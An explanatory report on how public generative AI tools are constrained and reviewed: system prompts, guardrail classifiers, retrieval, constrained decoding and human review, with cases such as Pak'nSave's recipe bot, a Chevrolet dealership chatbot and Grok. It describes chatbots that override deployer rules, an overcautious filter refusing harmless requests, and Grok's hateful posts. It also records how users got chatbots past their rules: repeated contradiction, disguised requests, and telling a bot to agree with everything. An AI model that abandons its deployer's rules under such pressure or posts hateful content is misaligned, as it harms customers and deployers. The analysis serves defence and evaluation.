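# Output constraints and human review in generative AI tools for the public

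## What these tools are and where their output can be checked

A consumer-facing generative tool is a computer system that the public uses directly and that produces text or images in response to what people type, say or upload. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators, answer engines (search tools that write out an answer instead of listing links), and the help window on a shop's website if a language model writes the replies. Each tool runs on a model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text or images and uses them to produce new material. An output constraint is any measure that limits what the tool can produce or show. Human review is a person's judgement on an output or a conversation, made before the user sees the output, during the conversation, or afterwards.

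The same model may also be used in a hospital's records system or a law firm's drafting software, where an expert can check its output. A radiologist who reads a machine-written summary can compare it with the scan, and has years of training that help in spotting some errors. The user of a public tool usually has neither the source material nor the training, and no expert reviews the answer first, so the user may act on a mistake.

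The company behind a public tool also cannot predict what people will ask. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. These categories are very broad, and "practical guidance" could cover questions about a failed cake or a rash. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on the same study, reports that messages unrelated to work make up more than 70% of consumer use. People also bring ChatGPT a broader range of tasks the longer they use it, according to *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), published by its maker, OpenAI.

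### Scripted and generative chatbots

Older chatbots choose among replies written in advance. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report on evidence up to 2023, describes two common designs: menus that branch as the customer picks options, and keywords that trigger preset answers. With either design, a bank employee can read every possible reply before launch. A scripted reply can still be out of date, but everyone who receives it gets the same error, and one edit corrects it.

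Scripts don't cover every problem. Customers complained to the CFPB of "doom loops", in which the chatbot kept returning the same unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. One had received a debt-collection notice from a company where they had no account, and the chat window repeatedly told them to log in.

A generative chatbot composes a new reply each time. The language model calculates how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question may get different answers. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on who answers for the errors of language models, gives a hypothetical example in which ten replies to one clinical question fall into three groups by meaning, of seven, two and one.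 Entropy measures this spread. It is calculated by multiplying each group's share by the natural logarithm of that share, adding up the results and changing the sign. Here it is about 0.80, compared with 0 for full agreement and about 1.10 for an even three-way split.

If a model's answers to the same question vary widely, it may be making them up. Consistent answers prove little, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times in a row. A good reply today is therefore only weak evidence about the reply that the next customer will get. Missing information causes another problem. A database with no matching record returns nothing, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, whereas a language model always returns something, which may be a refusal, a hedge or a fluent answer that it has made up.

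### One message from arrival to review

In an invented example, an online kitchenware shop has a chat window on its site. The shop is the deployer, the company that offers the tool to the public. It rents the language model from the provider, the company that built it. A customer writes that the kettle she bought in March has a crack near the handle. She asks whether she can still get a refund and whether the kettle is safe to use in the meantime. Under the shop's rules, she has six months to claim a refund on a faulty item. The safe answer to her second question is to stop using the kettle at once.

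Some limits are in place before the user types anything. The provider has trained the model on people's preferences between replies, so it tends to decline certain requests. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe the resulting assurance as statistical. Training examples cover only a small part of what people might say, so training makes good behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

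Her message first goes through an input check. This is a guardrail, meaning a check outside the answering model that can block, replace or redirect a request or an answer. It typically relies on a classifier, a second model that scores a text or image for a category of harm or rule-breaking, such as hate speech or self-harm. The guardrail acts when the score reaches a set level, called the threshold. At this point the shop can end the exchange before the model replies, or remove a card number that the customer has pasted in by accident. The input check cannot stop a bad answer to an innocent question, and it lets the kettle question through because that question is innocent.

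Next the software places the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, ahead of her message. The instructions might be to discuss only orders and products and to send questions about electrical safety to staff. A good system prompt can prevent many unsuitable replies, but Ramnauth and colleagues stress that a prompt cannot ensure the requested behaviour, and that small changes in wording can lead to quite different responses. Besides, somebody at the shop wrote the prompt weeks ago, without this customer in mind.

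The next stage is retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software finds relevant passages in a chosen collection, here the shop's policies and product manuals, and the model answers from them. The shop can keep bad material out of the answer by excluding it from the collection. If last year's refund page is still there and the search picks it, the model may repeat an outdated rule. The error will be hard to catch in later checks because the reply will match its source.

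During generation, the software can restrict which words the model may choose. Ramnauth and colleagues note that such methods can guarantee a reply's form, for example that it follows a fixed template, but leave its meaning open. The reply "You can safely go on using the kettle" could therefore meet the constraint even if the kettle were dangerous. Better training would make such errors rarer, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt that it can remove them altogether. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a proof that a model whose probabilities match its training data must invent some facts, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear in that data only once.

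Only the output check can inspect a complete answer. It can measure groundedness, the degree to which the passages supplied to the model support the answer. Suppose a draft tells a shop's customer that the refund period is six months, that they should fill in a form, that postage is free, and that the kettle is safe to use in the meantime. The shop's documents support only the first three claims. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example with the same proportions, in which the answer scores 0.75 and the system holds it for review because the threshold is 0.85. A guardrail could instead substitute a standard warning. Either way, the customer never sees the dangerous claim, and this is the last point at which it can be stopped before they do. Each check that the deployer adds makes the customer wait longer.

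Many tools avoid the delay by displaying the reply word by word as the model produces it. The output check must then run on fragments of the reply, or finish after the customer has started reading. The tool can cut the reply short, delete it or add a correction underneath, but the customer may already have acted on what they read.

After displaying the reply, the system logs the message, the passages retrieved, the reply, and perhaps the scores. If the log includes the versions of the model and system prompt, the shop can later find out what went wrong and which other customers got the same advice. Logging doesn't prevent anything in the current conversation, and it leaves the shop holding whatever people confided in the chat. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that supervising a model's training does not.

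Last, a member of staff reads a sample of the logs. If they find an error, the shop can correct the refund page or rewrite the system prompt, which can stop the error from recurring. But sampling is slow to find rare errors. If staff read one in a thousand conversations, chosen at random, an error must reach about 700 customers before staff are more likely than not to have seen it.

Image generators follow much the same path, with a check on the request and another on the finished picture.

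### Two kinds of error

Any automatic check can make two kinds of error. It can stop something harmless, which is called a false positive, or let something harmful through, which is called a false negative. An email spam filter produces a false positive when it sends a wedding invitation to the junk folder, and a false negative when it leaves a scam in the inbox.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested an input filter called Jev and reports that it missed some harmful requests and blocked some harmless ones. The filter blocked 517 of 520 harmful requests in one standard collection. In another, which also includes harmless requests, it blocked 181 of 200 harmful requests and 24 harmless ones. The model behind the filter refused three more harmless requests, so most of the needless refusals came from the filter. The program that counted refusals also misclassified a good answer to a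 question about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The kettle shop would probably accept some needless hand-overs to staff if that meant fewer dangerous replies, but a general chatbot that refused to answer whenever a knife was mentioned would be useless to cooks.

### Where people come in

Automatic checks make both kinds of error, but the largest tools handle too many messages for people to read them all. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In mid-2025, when it had some 700 million weekly users, it handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.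 At ten seconds a message, reading the mid-2025 traffic would take nearly 870,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, every day of the week. A small shop could read all its chats the next morning, but its customers would already have seen them.

Human review therefore has to be selective, and it can come at four moments.

Before release, people examine the tool as a whole. Part of this work is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Developers can then fix the faults before they harm customers, and each fix benefits every later conversation. But the public will try things that the testers didn't think of.

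In review before publication, a person approves each output before it is released. If the kitchenware shop uses the model to draft its product descriptions, an employee can correct each draft before it goes on the site. Only this arrangement has someone read the exact words before any customer does. It suits work that can wait, which excludes most live chat. It also depends on the employee reading each draft carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may lead someone who has approved two hundred good drafts in a row to only glance at the next one.

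A member of staff can take over during a conversation. This is a form of escalation, which means passing a case from an automated check to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. A classifier's score or a customer's request for a human can trigger it. In one survey cited by the CFPB, 78% of consumers who had used a chatbot needed a person after the chatbot failed them, which suggests considerable demand for escalation. Staff who step in can change how the conversation ends, but not what the tool has already told the customer.

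When a classifier, a user's complaint or an outside report flags a conversation, a reviewer reads it. By then the harm may have happened, and the reviewer's job is to limit it and prevent further cases. Software can help by summarising why it raised the flag. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents such a safeguard, warns that these explanations may mislead and recommends using them to support reviewers' judgement, not replace it.

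A company that promises "human oversight" could mean any of these four. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers, too, often refer to oversight without stating who reviews the output, what evidence they use, and what power they have to overrule the machine.

### Provider and deployer

OpenAI builds the model behind ChatGPT and offers the chatbot to the public, so it is both provider and deployer. Often the provider and deployer are separate companies. The CFPB found that banks commonly relied on outside technology firms for their chatbots. In 2022, for instance, Wells Fargo announced an assistant built on Google's cloud platform. A third company, which Chaturvedi and colleagues call an integrator, may connect the model to the document search, the prompts and the chat window.

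This division of labour makes it easy for each side to think that the other is checking. The provider has tested its model for general dangers and supplies filters for them, but it has never seen the kitchenware shop's refund rules and could hardly check answers against them, so it leaves that to the shop. Nobody at the shop knows how to examine a language model, and because the product came with filters and a record of testing, the shop assumes that safety was part of the purchase. Both positions are reasonable, but the sentence about the cracked kettle goes unchecked because it fits none of the provider's usual categories of harm and nobody at the shop has read it.

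Even a thorough joint test becomes outdated, because providers alter models and safety filters after release and deployers edit their documents and instructions. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the system an inspector sees may not be the one running a week later. They also report that deployments routinely lack a named person or body accountable for them. Legal liability is a separate matter, but the provider and deployer can agree in their contract before launch who runs each check, who reads the alerts, who must give notice of a change, and who may switch the tool off outside working hours.

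## Setting the scope and instructing the model

Before anyone can check an answer, the deployer has to decide the tool's scope, meaning which questions it should answer. In practice, the scope is a written list of topics, each marked with whether the tool should answer, refuse, or redirect the user to a person or an official source.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants a chatbot on its website. The staff start from the questions that customers already ask at the counter and by phone. For each one they consider what would happen if the chatbot got it wrong and the customer believed it. Five requests, from the least harmful mistake to the most harmful, might come out like this:

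| Request | If the answer is wrong | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you write my daughter's essay on penicillin?" | A poor mark | Refuse, and list what it can help with |
| "When does the Mill Road branch close today?" | A wasted trip | Answer from the list of branches |
| "Will these hay fever tablets make me drowsy?" | The customer drives while sleepy | Answer from the leaflet, always with the driving warning |
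| "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" | Possible kidney damage | Give a general caution and redirect to a pharmacist |
| "My toddler has swallowed some of my heart tablets." | Possibly death | Show a fixed emergency message at once |

The entries in the right-hand column depend on more than the harm a wrong answer could do. A bad essay does little harm, but the pharmacy gains nothing from writing essays, and somebody would have to test every extra topic. In the toddler's case, a refusal would be about the worst reply. The staff therefore need to rate the harm of giving no answer as well as the harm of giving a wrong one.

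Most of the disagreement will be about the cases in the middle of the table. The leaflet is good enough for most people who ask about drowsiness, but a customer who adds that she is pregnant, or that she also takes sleeping tablets, needs a pharmacist. The scope has to include a rule for such cases. If the pharmacy redirected every question about medicines, its pharmacists would spend much of the day reading leaflets aloud, and some customers would give up waiting and guess. The pharmacy also needs somewhere to send customers who ask at two in the morning.

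Real scopes can be much shorter. *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism* (2025) describes a chatbot for visitors to Hsinchu, Taiwan. It handles food, lodging, transport, safety and accessibility. It refuses any other request and directs the user back to those subjects. It should prefer official sources for information about closures and hazards.

### The system prompt

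The easiest way to enforce a scope is to write it into the system prompt. For their *OffTopicEval* experiment, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 special-purpose assistants this way. Each prompt gave the assistant's role, what it may and must not do, rules for resisting attempts to change its instructions, a fallback reply for out-of-scope requests, and a few sample answers. The pharmacy could fill in the same outline in an afternoon and correct it in minutes.

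The model receives the system prompt and the customer's message as one text, with markers to show which is which. Providers train models to favour the system prompt when the two conflict, an order of priority that researchers call the instruction hierarchy. This training makes the model likely to comply, but no separate mechanism enforces the prompt's rules. However carefully staff write a rule, the model may still break it if a customer phrases a request in a certain way.

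McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, wrote 499 test cases for *IH-Benchmark* in which a user's request conflicts with a rule in the system prompt. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. They followed limits on topic and stance most often, at 93.8%, but kept required details in an answer only 68.7% of the time when the user pushed for their removal. These figures suggest that the pharmacy's chatbot would usually decline to write the essay, but might well drop the driving warning for a customer who wanted a one-word answer.

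The choice of model matters a lot. Among the twelve configurations that McCauley and colleagues report in detail, the average ranged from 60.4% for a Qwen 3 model to 98.3% for GPT 5.4. The wording of the rule also matters. When users asked outright for something forbidden, a plainly stated rule held in 78.3% of cases, while a version with added clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, held in 93.2%. General encouragement seems not to help. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that urging models to follow instructions better brought no improvement, and that some persona prompts lowered reliability by up to 8.2%.

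These percentages come from single messages, but a real customer can ask again. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) compared a user who contradicts the system's rule once with a user who does so in two successive turns. With ordinary prompts, most of the methods tested followed the rule less than 15% of the time after the second contradiction. Stronger prompts helped models recover from a single contradiction but were not enough against a repeated one. Extra training on which instructions take priority worked better. *IHDec* (2026) found the same decline, even in a model with a built-in signal for which text comes from the system. The paper suggests that this happens because the model tends to continue the pattern once the conversation contains replies in the form the user asked for.

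Off-topic requests may also look on-topic. Lei and colleagues took exam questions unrelated to an assistant's job and had another model reword them to resemble the assistant's normal work. One large Qwen 3 model refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. Llama 3.3 refused 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the disguised ones. A Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused 27% of legitimate questions.

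Lei and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in one score. If A is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant accepts and R the share of off-topic questions that it refuses, the score is 2AR / (A + R). An assistant that refuses everything or accepts everything scores zero, because either A or R is zero. The Mistral model scored about 80%, among the best of the 20 models tested.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 93.8% for topic limits in the HiddenLayer tests. The models differ, and Lei and colleagues scored open-weight models from 2025 or earlier here, so current ones may do better. But both groups tested a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, and in the HiddenLayer tests it kept to its topic and stance limits 73% of the time. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from how hard the testers tried to get the models to break their limits. For the pharmacy,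 the higher figure is a fair guide to how the chatbot will handle customers who stray off topic, and the lower one to how it will handle people determined to make it break its rules.

Models may follow system instructions less reliably when users send photographs, and pharmacy customers will want to send pictures of labels. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models that accept images. Their score for following the system's instructions was only 55.1 when the user's request was compatible with those instructions, and it fell to 17.3 under the most disruptive of five kinds of contrary request.

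### Refusals and partial answers

Refusals learned in training don't depend on the deployer's wording, so they apply in every product built on the model, even when the deployer forgot to mention a danger. The provider usually does this training, using people's preferences between replies. In a variant called constitutional AI, the model criticizes and revises its own drafts using a written set of principles, and the provider trains it on those criticisms and revisions.

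The provider's training won't teach the model which questions this pharmacy wants answered from the leaflet and which it wants referred to a pharmacist. The pharmacy could train the model further on its own examples, but it would have to collect them first and repeat the work whenever it changed its rules or switched models. Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which Ramnauth and colleagues describe as a persistent failure of current methods.

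A refusal can still direct the customer to help. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) sorts replies to contentious requests into several types, which the ibuprofen question can illustrate. "I can't discuss medicines" is a flat refusal. "I can't check that combination, but our pharmacist can, on this number" is a refusal with an alternative. A partial answer would tell the customer that ibuprofen doesn't suit everyone on blood pressure tablets, ask her not to take any yet, and connect her to the pharmacist. Another type of reply supplies everything requested along with a disclaimer. The pharmacy should count a reply like this, such as "This is not medical advice, but yes, you can take both", as a failure.

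The partial answer is best for this customer because it contains the one thing she needs to know before she reaches the pharmacist. It is also the hardest to get through training or a prompt, because the model has to stop at the right sentence. A flat refusal is easier to specify and test, which may be one reason users get so many of them.

### Menus and pre-written answers

A closed menu restricts what the customer can enter. If the pharmacy offers buttons for opening hours, orders and a list of its products, nobody can ask for an essay or type in new instructions. The software enforces this however persistent the customer is. But people have to recognise their problem in categories that someone else chose. A parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets shouldn't have to work out whether to press "Medicines" or "Children's health".

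Even with a menu, a customer who presses "Hay fever tablets" and then "Side effects" can get a wrong answer if the model writes the reply. Pre-written answers avoid this problem, as in the scripted chatbots that banks used before generative ones. A pharmacist writes the emergency message once, a colleague checks the telephone numbers, and every parent sees the same words. The message can't respond to details, such as which tablets the child took, so it has to direct every parent to someone who can take these details into account.

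The software should insert a prescribed refusal itself instead of asking the model to recite it. McCauley and colleagues tested prompts that stated a rule and prescribed the refusal to give when a user challenged it. Models satisfied both demands in 85.0% of cases, less often than they kept the strengthened rule alone. One DeepSeek model dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. It may still have kept the rule in many of the failed cases, since the scoring also required the prescribed refusal, but the omission still matters if the missing part is an emergency number.

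If customers type freely and the pharmacy keeps a stock of approved answers, a language model can match what they type to an approved answer without writing any text that customers see.

### Constrained decoding

For the matching job, the model must output one label from a short list and nothing else. Constrained decoding guarantees this by restricting which tokens (words or pieces of words) the system can pick. Suppose the pharmacy's labels are LEAFLET, PHARMACIST and EMERGENCY, each a single token, and the customer has asked about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets.

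1. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. LEAFLET gets 0.30, PHARMACIST 0.15 and EMERGENCY 0.05. The remaining 0.50 is spread over thousands of other tokens, such as "I" or "Ibuprofen", that could begin an ordinary reply.
2. The software sets the probability of every token outside the allowed list to zero.
3. It rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again. For each allowed token t, the new probability is P'(t) = P(t) / (sum of P over allowed tokens). The sum here is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50, so the three labels become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.
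4. The system picks from these three, either the most probable one or one at random in proportion to the new figures.

If a label has several tokens, the software repeats the steps for each one, allowing only tokens that can still lead to a label on the list.

A customer cannot make the system output a fourth label, because any fourth label has zero probability. But the pharmacy wanted PHARMACIST for this question and the most probable label is LEAFLET, so the output is correctly formatted but wrong. LEAFLET's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.60 only because the other possible outputs were removed, perhaps including the start of a sentence admitting doubt. The rise doesn't indicate greater confidence, since LEAFLET was twice as probable as PHARMACIST before the rescaling and still is.

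To allow for this, the pharmacy could add a label for unclear cases that sends the customer to a pharmacist, or accept LEAFLET only above a threshold of, say, 0.90. With either change, more customers would wait for a pharmacist to give them information that is already in the leaflet.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to sort conversations by topic. A strict output format limited the model to one label from a fixed list, so it could not invent a category or add a comment, though it could still choose the wrong label.

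The same method works for longer outputs. Ramnauth and colleagues mention software that turns a required format, such as a form with named fields, into rules for each step of generation. They warn that the output can be worse if the format doesn't suit the subject. A form with a compulsory field for "number of tablets" would force the model to enter a number even when the right answer is "none until you have spoken to someone".

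These five methods get stricter from the system prompt to constrained decoding, but the strictest apply to the fewest situations. The pharmacy would probably combine several, using a prompt and the provider's training for ordinary chat, and fixed text wherever a wrong word could injure someone.

### Three public failures

In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, which wrote recipes using leftovers that customers typed in. Newshub (2023) reported that people soon obtained recipes for a sandwich with ant poison and for an "aromatic water mix" of cleaning products that give off a toxic gas. The political commentator Liam Hehir, who got the water mix recipe, thought it shouldn't be hard to add a check for dangerous combinations. The chain's owner, Foodstuffs, said it had included rules against items that aren't ingredients, but these rules let some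 poisons through. A notice on the site warned that no human had reviewed the recipes, but this didn't make them safer.

A closed menu of foods would have prevented all of this, since nobody could have selected a cleaning product. Customers would have lost some of the fun, though. One of the successes in Supermarket News' *Using Stick-Tech To Help New Zealand Save Money* was a tart made with Smarties, and a menu offers Smarties only if someone has listed them. Accounts of the repair differ. DailyAI reported that Pak'nSave seemed to have replaced free typing with a set list, but when TRT World included fabric conditioner in a test, the bot returned a message about invalid ingredients. In December 2023, a press release carried by Scoop announced that turkey, ham, brandy snaps and pavlova had been added to the bot for Christmas. If the list was closed by then, someone had to keep it updated in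 this way. A list of safe foods would still not have prevented a recipe that undercooked the chicken.

The second case, also from 2023, involves a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, whose website had a chatbot that the software company Fullpath had built on ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), a visitor asked the chatbot for computer code, got it, and posted the exchange. Others joined in, and one got the chatbot to agree to sell a car for a dollar. An article in the AI Incident Database identifies the car as a new Chevrolet Tahoe and adds that the customer had first told the chatbot to agree with anything a customer said.

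Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, pointed out that most attempts had failed, and Business Insider saw logs in which the chatbot often brought the conversation back to cars. This is a reasonable defence of the prompt, but a low failure rate doesn't help much when the chatbot is public, because one screenshot of a failure is enough for a news story. The Autopian put the number of attempts that weekend at more than 3,000, and a chatbot that resisted 99.9% of them would still be expected to fail about three times.

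When The Autopian tried the chatbots about a day later, they refused every question that wasn't about cars. This restriction would have stopped them from writing computer code but not from agreeing to the one-dollar sale, because a car dealer's chatbot should discuss the price of a Tahoe. Preventing the sale required a pre-written answer to any message about a price or an offer, giving the list price from the dealer's records and explaining that only sales staff can agree to a deal. A shopper who wanted to haggle on a Sunday night would have had to wait, but Horwitz said most people ask about things like a brake light or a service appointment, so few shoppers would have been affected.

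The third failure began with the company's own instructions. Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where it replies to posts in public. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports that in July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to the software around Grok's language model brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. These instructions changed how Grok treated the posts it was reading. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company said that the language model itself was not the cause.

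This is xAI's account of its own mistake, and it may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Either way, the fault lay at least partly in what the company told the model. The dealership's model disobeyed its deployer, but in Grok's case better obedience to the system prompt would have been no protection and might have made the posts worse.

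The constraint therefore had to work whatever the instructions were. One option was to train the model to refuse hateful content, though whatever training Grok had was not enough. A separate filter on each finished reply would probably have caught the crudest posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes the company as having "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Such a filter would also block some replies to people who ask what a Nazi slogan means or why a post is antisemitic, and it would fit poorly with xAI's instruction to Grok not to avoid giving offence.

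xAI could also have required a second person to approve each change to the instructions, and rerun a fixed set of test questions before the change went live. That would have slowed every later update, including urgent corrections. Engadget reports that the company instead removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. Publication lets outsiders notice a sentence like the one Czopek quotes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) cautions that the text of a prompt may not reveal its actual effects, and that somebody has to test what the model does with it.

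## Tying answers to approved sources

A system prompt can limit a council's chatbot to rubbish collection, but it won't usually include this year's collection charges. The model's knowledge comes from its training text, which may be out of date, describe a different town, or not mention the subject. When a user asks a question, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the facts from pages the deployer has approved. The prompt instructs the model to use only those pages, but the model may fail to follow this instruction, as it may any other.

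### From web page to answer

Suppose the council charges £40 to collect up to three large items from a home, or £10 if the resident receives housing benefit. Both prices are on one web page, with the £10 price some way below the £40 one. A resident types "how much to get rid of my old sofa".

Before she types anything, staff choose which pages the chatbot may use, leaving out drafts, news items and old price lists. The software then splits each page into passages, since a search can match a short passage on one subject more precisely than a long page on several. If it cuts after every 200 words, the £40 charge and the £10 reduction may end up in separate passages, and the model may get only the first. Cutting at the page's headings makes this less likely. Each passage should also include its page title and headings, because "The charge is £40" is unclear on its own.

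The search has to find the right passage even though the page uses the words "large items" and never "sofa". Semantic search does this by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the question. The software then calculates the cosine similarity between the question's vector q and each passage's vector p:

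similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The software calculates q · p by multiplying the vectors' corresponding numbers and adding the results. |q| and |p| are the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question's vector is (3, 4), this year's price page is (12, 5), and last year's price page, which staff forgot to remove, is (4, 3). This year's page scores (36 + 20) / (5 × 13) = 0.86. Last year's scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the search puts the outdated page first.

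This calculation doesn't account for whether a page is still true. Re-ranking reorders the pages using other information, such as their date or type. One simple method multiplies each score by a weight. If old price lists get a weight of 0.5 and current ones a weight of 1, the scores become 0.48 and 0.86, and this year's page comes first.

Some messages shouldn't be answered from the collection. The tool should reply to "Hello" with a greeting, to "Should I sue the council?" with a referral, and to "When do you come?" by asking for the address. A router sorts messages by what the user wants and selects a suitable kind of reply. It may run before the search to save time. If it misclassifies the sofa question as shopping, the resident gets a refusal even though the answer was in the collection.

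The model then writes a reply from the passages and cites the pages they came from. The software can catch invented links by checking that every link in the reply belongs to a page the search found. A valid link doesn't prove that the page supports the sentence next to it, so the resident still has to open the page and read it.

Sometimes the approved sources don't contain the answer. If a resident lives on a houseboat and no page mentions houseboats, the council's chatbot can give a partial answer, with the normal charge and a telephone number for the rest, or decline to answer. It should not say "There are no special rules for houseboats", because the council may have rules that the sources don't cover.

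### Wrong passage, wrong reading, missing exception

A RAG system can mislead the resident in three ways, and a groundedness check will reliably catch only one of them.

| Error | What the resident reads | Would a groundedness check catch it? | Where to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage found | "£35", from last year's price list | No, because the passage supports the answer | The collection, the search or the re-ranking |
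| Right passage misread | "£40 for each item" | Usually | The model, the prompt or the output check |
| Exception left out | "£40", although she receives housing benefit | No, because the passage does give £40 | The splitting, the number of passages supplied, or an instruction to include conditions |

The resident sees a confidently worded sentence about money in all three cases. Staff can tell the errors apart only if the log includes the passages the model received.

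### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services in the GOV.UK app. It draws on about 80,000 pages of guidance and does not attempt to give advice. It became available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

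The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how its developers carried out each step. They filter pages to favour authoritative and current ones, remove any that contain personal information, and split the rest into sections that keep their headings. They chose an Amazon embedding model for the search, which balanced quality against the amount of computing required. They also reviewed every document type on the site with content specialists and weighted each type for re-ranking, but the search still fails for some phrasings.

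The router is a language model that chooses from a fixed set of response strategies, including separate ones for greetings, requests for advice, and questions that the guidance can answer. As with the pharmacy's labels, the fixed set prevents the model from inventing a strategy, but it can still choose the wrong one. The answering model receives each passage with a description of its page and its headings, and must cite the content it uses. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the user gets a partial answer that points to the nearest relevant page. A guardrail checks the finished answer before the user sees it. Users wait an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer.

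The developers judge every change by six criteria, the first of which is groundedness. Factual accuracy means that a response's facts match GOV.UK, and factual completeness means that it includes all necessary details. Relevance and answer rate cover whether the chatbot addresses the question and handles out-of-scope questions properly. Reliability means consistent performance and answers, and reputational safety means avoiding inappropriate or inaccurate material that would embarrass the government. A change must improve at least one criterion without worsening another. A chatbot could leave an exception out of every answer and still score perfectly for groundedness, but checking for completeness can catch the omission.

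Subject experts and automated tools both mark the answers. The automated tools include a language model that judges the answers and a set of reference answers for comparison. The judge model can mark thousands of answers after each change, which would take experts weeks, but it may miss the same exception that the answering model missed. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so many "inaccurate" answers are correct but leave out part of what the user asked.

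The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy by this measure rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The developers credit both their own work and better language models, but don't estimate how much each contributed. In the most recent pilot, they reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If the 90% comes from that review, its margin of sampling error is less than two percentage points either way, but a stricter or more lenient marker could easily change it by more. The pilot's user survey was much smaller. If its figures come from the 45 responses the team analysed, the 73% who found the chatbot useful were 33 people.

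The accuracy figure also needs to be read alongside the answer rate. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of in-scope questions, partly because the developers had it ask a clarifying question when the user's wording is ambiguous. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) get an accurate answer, about 9% get a flawed one, and 12% get none. The developers would rather give no answer than a misleading one, which is surely right for tax and benefits.

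### Acting on the other tenth

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes in Britain, asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. It published three of the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest required a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold and mentioned other circumstances that could require one.

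The tool wrongly told testers that no capital gains tax would arise from giving a house to a sister. The tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. The search may have retrieved the wrong passage, such as guidance on gifts between husband and wife, which usually create no tax bill, or the model may have misread the right one.

The third answer left out a condition, or at least stated it too late. The testers wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to return their heating payment. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is correct if the pension is their only income. But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so another £3,000 would make the answer wrong. Further down, the reply did suggest checking the threshold, and it linked to the right page. Markers might reasonably disagree about whether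 to pass this answer.

LITRG concluded that accuracy on its questions was below 90%, but gave no figure. It noted that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. Its test therefore can't refute the 90% figure, which is an average over all topics. The test does give a reason to doubt that accuracy is that high for tax, where a missing condition often changes what somebody owes.

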